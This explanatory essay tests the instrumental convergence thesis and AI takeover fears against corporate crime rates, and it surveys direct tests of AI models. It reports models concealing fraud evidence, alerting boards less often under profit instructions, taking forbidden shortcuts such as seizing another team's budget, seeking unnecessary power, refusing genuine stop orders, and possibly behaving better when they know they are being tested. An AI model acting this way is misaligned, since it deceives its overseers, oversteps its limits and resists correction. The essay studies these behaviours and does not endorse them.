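Hardly anyone would deny Goal Realization, the weak version of the thesis. The strong version is Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people want money, but few rob banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it.

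One common defense of the strong version starts from *misalignment*, the difficulty of giving a machine exactly the goals its designers want. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but it can be harmless, as in a machine that gives slightly too much weight to green tea. A catastrophe requires a machine that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, and Thorstad finds that the known failures fall far short of this. In one of them, a simple program that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests.

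Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o said it would not, on moral grounds. This answer is weak evidence of how it would act, since Enron committed fraud despite having a written code of ethics.

The other defense is a 2021 mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They considered every way of shuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes, and proved that at least as many of the shuffled versions favor keeping more options open as favor the reverse. Shutdown leaves no options, so most versions favor avoiding it.

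Thorstad replies that we can learn little about any real agent from such a count. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle that person's values make one of the crimes the favorite, but nobody would conclude that the person is 75% likely to commit a crime. People do not get their values by a random shuffle, and machines that learn from large amounts of human writing may not either. Oddly, the theorem also implies that if designers replaced the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the machine counted sheep forever, most shuffles would make the machine prefer to go there.

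If counting the goals agents could have is a poor guide to how they behave, counting what actual agents do should be a better one. The corporate record is appealing mainly because it makes that second count possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the strong version in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare superintelligent machines to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all need fuel. They argue that almost any such machine would want to survive, gather resources and prevent the creation of rivals. It would harm people out of indifference, not malice, because its strange goals would give it no reason to keep them alive and free. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a machine could care deeply about humans, but they don't expect a race to build superintelligence to produce one that does.

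Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for a machine with open-ended goals that could take over easily. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that whether taking over is worthwhile usually depends on how hard it is. Controlling the universe might well help someone find romance, but it is so difficult that it is not worth considering. A superintelligent machine would find a takeover easier than a person would. Whether it would be so much easier that takeover becomes the best plan for most goals is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly assume that it would be.

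### When the usefulness of power predicts behavior

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much anyone can predict about an agent from the usefulness of power alone. Suppose an agent's goals are unknown, but it always picks the option with the highest expected value. One option gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other would, and something else as well.

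Tarsney calls power *weakly* convergent if an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is practically certain to. With this definition, power is strictly convergent. It becomes absolutely convergent if the extra power widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as a large sum of money roughly does.

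So there is some truth in the thesis, but most real choices open some doors and close others. Say there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The better option depends on how easily the agent is satisfied (values run from 0 to 1):

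| Agent | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals cannot tell which option it will take. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can avoid this problem.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Nothing could serve its goals better, so an agent with a good chance at such power will be tempted unless it would have to give up a lot to get it or its prospects are already excellent. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting behavior in a world where many powerful agents check each other. Corporations operate in such a world, so most of them might behave moderately even if near-absolute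 power would tempt nearly all of them.

Tarsney also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from someone else. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone who spoke up, each of them has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer, one agent's gain is at least partly another's loss.

### The argument from corporations

Grace took the usual case for catastrophic risk from AI and applied it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that would be best for everyone. "Maximize revenue" is a useful aim for a while, but a company with enough influence could pursue it in ways that badly harm society. Corporations can also gather power and resources more easily than individuals can. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, because it implies that corporations threaten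 human existence, and few people believe that they do.

Grace recognizes that corporations may be safer than AI because they consist of people, or because they are not clever enough or do not act coherently enough to be as dangerous. If so, an argument that AI is dangerous must include that reason and show that machines are different.

Grace did not use crime rates, and the criminologists who collected them were not writing about machines. Putting the two together gives a more specific argument, which can be reconstructed like this:

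1. Large corporations are acquisitive agents, because they persistently seek money, markets and influence.
2. If acquisitive agents disempowered others by default, most large corporations would offend gravely, and many would do so often.
3. Few large corporations do. Officials caught about 11% in a serious crime during the 1970s, and only 2.9% of a later sample were frequent offenders.
4. Acquisitive agents therefore do not disempower others by default.
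5. A machine that seeks resources is an acquisitive agent.
6. Unless machines differ in some relevant way, people should therefore not expect such a machine to disempower them by default.

The second premise relies on grave offenses as a sign of disempowerment. They are a poor sign because many of them take no power from anyone, and some ways of taking power are legal.

The third premise is less secure if we count only offenses that take power from people. Between 12% and 24% of Clinard and Yeager's corporations had such a violation on record within two years. If the same companies offended in every two-year period, the share over ten years would be no higher. If the periods were independent, it would be between 47% and 75%. "Few" fairly describes the companies caught in serious crimes, but it may be wrong for companies that illegally take some power from workers, competitors or the public.

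### Three meanings of "default"

The argument also depends on an ambiguous word. "By default" can describe usual behavior, behavior without restraint, or behavior once an agent can get away with it:

| What "by default" means | What would test it | What corporate records can show |
|---|---|---|
| What most agents do | The share of companies that offend under present conditions | A good deal, apart from hidden offenses |
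| What agents do without restraint | Companies that face no laws, rivals or reluctant employees | A little, from places and periods with lax rules |
| What agents do once they can get away with it | Companies that have become too strong or too well hidden for anyone to stop | Almost nothing |

A count of past violations can't distinguish a company that would never bribe an official from one that would start tomorrow if it were sure no auditor could find out. Both could have the same record of twenty years without a violation.

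People who fear an AI takeover mostly have in mind an AI that acts like the opportunistic company. In the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It*, the machine avoids suspicion until people can no longer interfere, so we would expect years of good behavior first. The reconstructed argument can show that most acquisitive agents behave tolerably under supervision, but that does not contradict the scenario.

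Foreign bribery comes closest to testing the other two meanings. The foreign payoffs of the early 1970s, before Congress banned them, show that some companies will buy influence when the law does not forbid it. Even after the ban, bribes were profitable on average, yet only an estimated 23% of companies with foreign sales ran a bribery program at any time over three decades. If that estimate is right, most companies passed up a crime they could probably have got away with. But the average covers only bribes that companies chose to pay, and many of the other companies may never have had such a good opportunity.

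### Companies under the law

Critics can object that all of these companies were under legal supervision. A low rate of offending under supervision is not evidence that the rate would be low without it, just as how people drive near a speed camera is a poor guide to how they drive elsewhere.

Fines cannot have been the main restraint, at least in the 1970s, when most were $5,000 or less. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a stronger restraint, which is that the law can also punish managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, much of the profit would go to people other than those who had risked prison. Directors and employees also have their own interests and consciences, so a company rarely acts against the wishes of everyone in it.

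An AI system contains no people who might refuse to break the law, and no court can send it to prison. If such refusals and the threat of prison explain much of corporations' good behavior, the corporate record is weaker evidence about machines. But developers can inspect a machine, retrain it or switch it off, which no government can do to a manager. As long as those controls work, what matters is how the machine behaves under supervision. The comparison with corporations cannot show whether the controls would keep working on a machine much more capable than its supervisors.

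Companies may also lose some of their restraints as they hand work to AI. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), an experiment at McGill University, put 16 models in charge of protecting a company's profits. In a majority of instances, they suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a subtler effect from 3,600 trials with eight models. An instruction to maximize profit made the models judge ambiguous safety warnings less severely, by 6.8 percentage points. It also cut the rate at which they alerted the company's board by 13.9 points, even though it warned them against hiding serious risks. These scenarios were invented, but they suggest that a company run largely by such agents could behave worse than the companies in the surveys.

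### Companies that could not take over anyway

A corporation that cannot disempower a society will not do so, whatever its motives, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about those motives. The strength of this evidence is measured by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the strong thesis is false divided by its probability if the thesis is true.

The evidence is that no corporation in the surveys took over a society. Let *a* be the probability that any of them could have. Suppose that, given the ability, at least one would have done it with 90% probability if the strong thesis is true and 10% if it is false. These numbers are only illustrative. The ratio is then

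$$\frac{1 - 0.1a}{1 - 0.9a}$$

Someone who starts out 50% confident in the thesis should end up here:

| Chance that any corporation was able | Likelihood ratio against the thesis | Confidence in the thesis afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 10% | 1.09 | 48% |
| 1% | 1.008 | 49.8% |

If corporations certainly had the ability, their restraint would be strong evidence. At a 1% chance, it should hardly change anyone's mind.

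Five hundred corporations provide little more evidence than one, because the same governments hold all of them back. Multiplying the ratio of 1.008 by itself 500 times gives about 56, which would seem decisive, but the multiplication is valid only if each company has its own independent chance of being able to take over.

The English East India Company had its own army and used it to take control of large parts of India, which it governed until 1858. One famous case doesn't give a rate, but it shows that the surveys record nothing similar partly because modern states are strong enough to prevent it.

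*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments are the better comparison for AI because they are the most powerful human organizations. Some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on many people, and some have built nuclear arsenals. Some corporations would plausibly keep such weapons too if governments let them. The reply leaves open whether the record of governments strengthens or weakens the case for AI risk. Either way, corporations alone are a poor basis for inference, because that sample leaves out the most powerful organizations.

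Inability is a much weaker explanation for why companies don't commit smaller offenses, since nearly any large company has a competitor it could collude with or an official it could try to bribe. The surveys are therefore evidence about Goal Pursuit on an ordinary scale, and they show that many companies do not take every illegal advantage within reach. This may not extend to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because a company that turns down a small, risky gain might still accept an enormous, safe one.

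### Hidden and minor offenses

Undetected crime could also make the corporate record look better than it is. Officials caught 11% of large companies committing serious crimes in the 1970s. If more than half of large companies committed such crimes, a guilty company had less than about a 22% chance of getting caught during the decade.

That is possible, given the 6.4% estimate for foreign bribery, and cartels have just as much reason to be secretive. The claim that most companies do not commit such crimes is therefore plausible but not certain. Hidden crime matters less to the strong thesis, because a company could keep a cartel secret for decades but could hardly hide taking control of a country.

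Almost every large company breaks some rule, but many of the violations in the Dutch inspection records look like carelessness or a lack of expertise, and in other studies minor and serious offenses had different predictors. This evidence doesn't support the objection that companies ignore rules whenever that is convenient and that the serious offenders have merely had better opportunities.

But the objection applies more strongly to a machine that harms people through indifference than to one that craves power. More than half of the violations in Clinard and Yeager's survey were harms from indifference, such as pollution. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar attitude from a superintelligence that wants the world's resources, so setting these offenses aside as by-products would leave out some of the evidence most relevant to their argument. The record shows that indifference is common among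 acquisitive agents, and that the harm usually stays limited when victims can sue, regulators can intervene and the company needs both customers and workers.

### When a few offenders are enough

Most agents could be harmless and the danger could still be great, because a single catastrophe might be enough. If 100 agents each had an independent 2.9% chance of being a frequent offender, the share in Simpson and colleagues' sample, the chance of at least one among them would be

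$$1 - (1 - 0.029)^{100} \approx 0.95$$

Even a group of 24 agents would be slightly more likely than not to include a serious lawbreaker. Anyone who plans to release many separately developed machines therefore has more reason to worry about the worst of them than about the typical one.

This calculation does not show that a takeover is 95% likely, because repeated fraud or pollution is very different from trying to disempower humanity. If one in a hundred frequent offenders would attempt that, the rate falls to 0.029%, and a group of 100 independent agents would have only about a 3% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require roughly 10,000 agents. Nobody knows the right fraction, and we cannot estimate it from the corporate record.

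An attempt also has to succeed. Simpson and colleagues' sample contained about 100 frequent offenders, and society survived them because courts, competitors and better-behaved companies limited the damage. A minority of offenders threatens society's survival only if one of them can overpower all the others or do something irreversible. Other machines might help contain a dangerous one, but they are less likely to if they are copies of it.

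### Why copies are not independent draws

Unlike a hundred companies, which have different founders, managers and histories, a hundred copies of an AI model have the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. If training has given one copy a dangerous tendency, the others have it too, so releasing them is more like drawing one agent and copying it 100 times than drawing 100 agents independently.

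*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of agents running on copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Ten such agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone.

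Using different models only partly helps, because their errors still had a correlation of 0.40. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company.

A tendency to offend could be more or less correlated than forecasting errors are, but borrowing these figures gives an idea of what correlation does. The table uses the *beta-binomial* model, in which agents share an unknown tendency to offend that averages 2.9%:

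| Correlation between 100 agents | Chance of at least one offender | Average number of offenders when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 95% | 3 |
| 0.40 (as between different models) | 18% | 16 |
| 0.68 (as between copies) | 9% | 33 |
| 1 (identical behavior) | 2.9% | 100 |

If agents are copies of one another, their offenses are correlated, so trouble is rarer but involves many more of them at once. Copies are therefore safer than independent agents when any single offender could cause a catastrophe, but more dangerous when it would take many offenders working together. Copies might also find it easier to cooperate, and Arbital lists perfectly coordinated copies among the advantages a machine could have over a corporation. The frequent offenders among American companies, by contrast, had no common purpose, and many were probably competitors.

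Even exact copies of an AI model do not always act alike, because they meet different situations and their responses vary partly by chance. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office and computing tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut, usually against the rules, such as taking another team's budget without approval. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of all cases, so differences between models clearly mattered, but both avoided the shortcut in most trials. A model that rarely misbehaves on any one task will still misbehave somewhere if people use it for millions of tasks, and we cannot infer how often from corporate base rates.

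### Direct tests of AI systems

Direct tests are better evidence than corporate records about how current AI systems behave, because they measure the systems themselves and include the trials in which nothing went wrong. The rates so far are low. Across 1,680 trials, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models took the shortcut 5.1% of the time. The rate rose from 2% to 18% when the honest route was blocked, but telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In *SysAdmin* (2026), Azarm, Wei and Nambiar put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and estimated that they sought unnecessary power in 0% to 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model. That estimate excludes refusals to obey a genuine order to stop, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of such orders because it took them for a trick. The tests also have serious gaps, since the tasks were short,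 none offered a chance at great power, and a model that realized it was being tested might have behaved better than usual. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cautions that a model's output does not establish that it has a matching internal goal or would act the same way elsewhere. Corporate records remain the better evidence about how well laws and rivals contain powerful agents over time, because they cover decades of real conduct with real money at stake, but neither source shows what an agent would do if it could take over and expected to get away with it.
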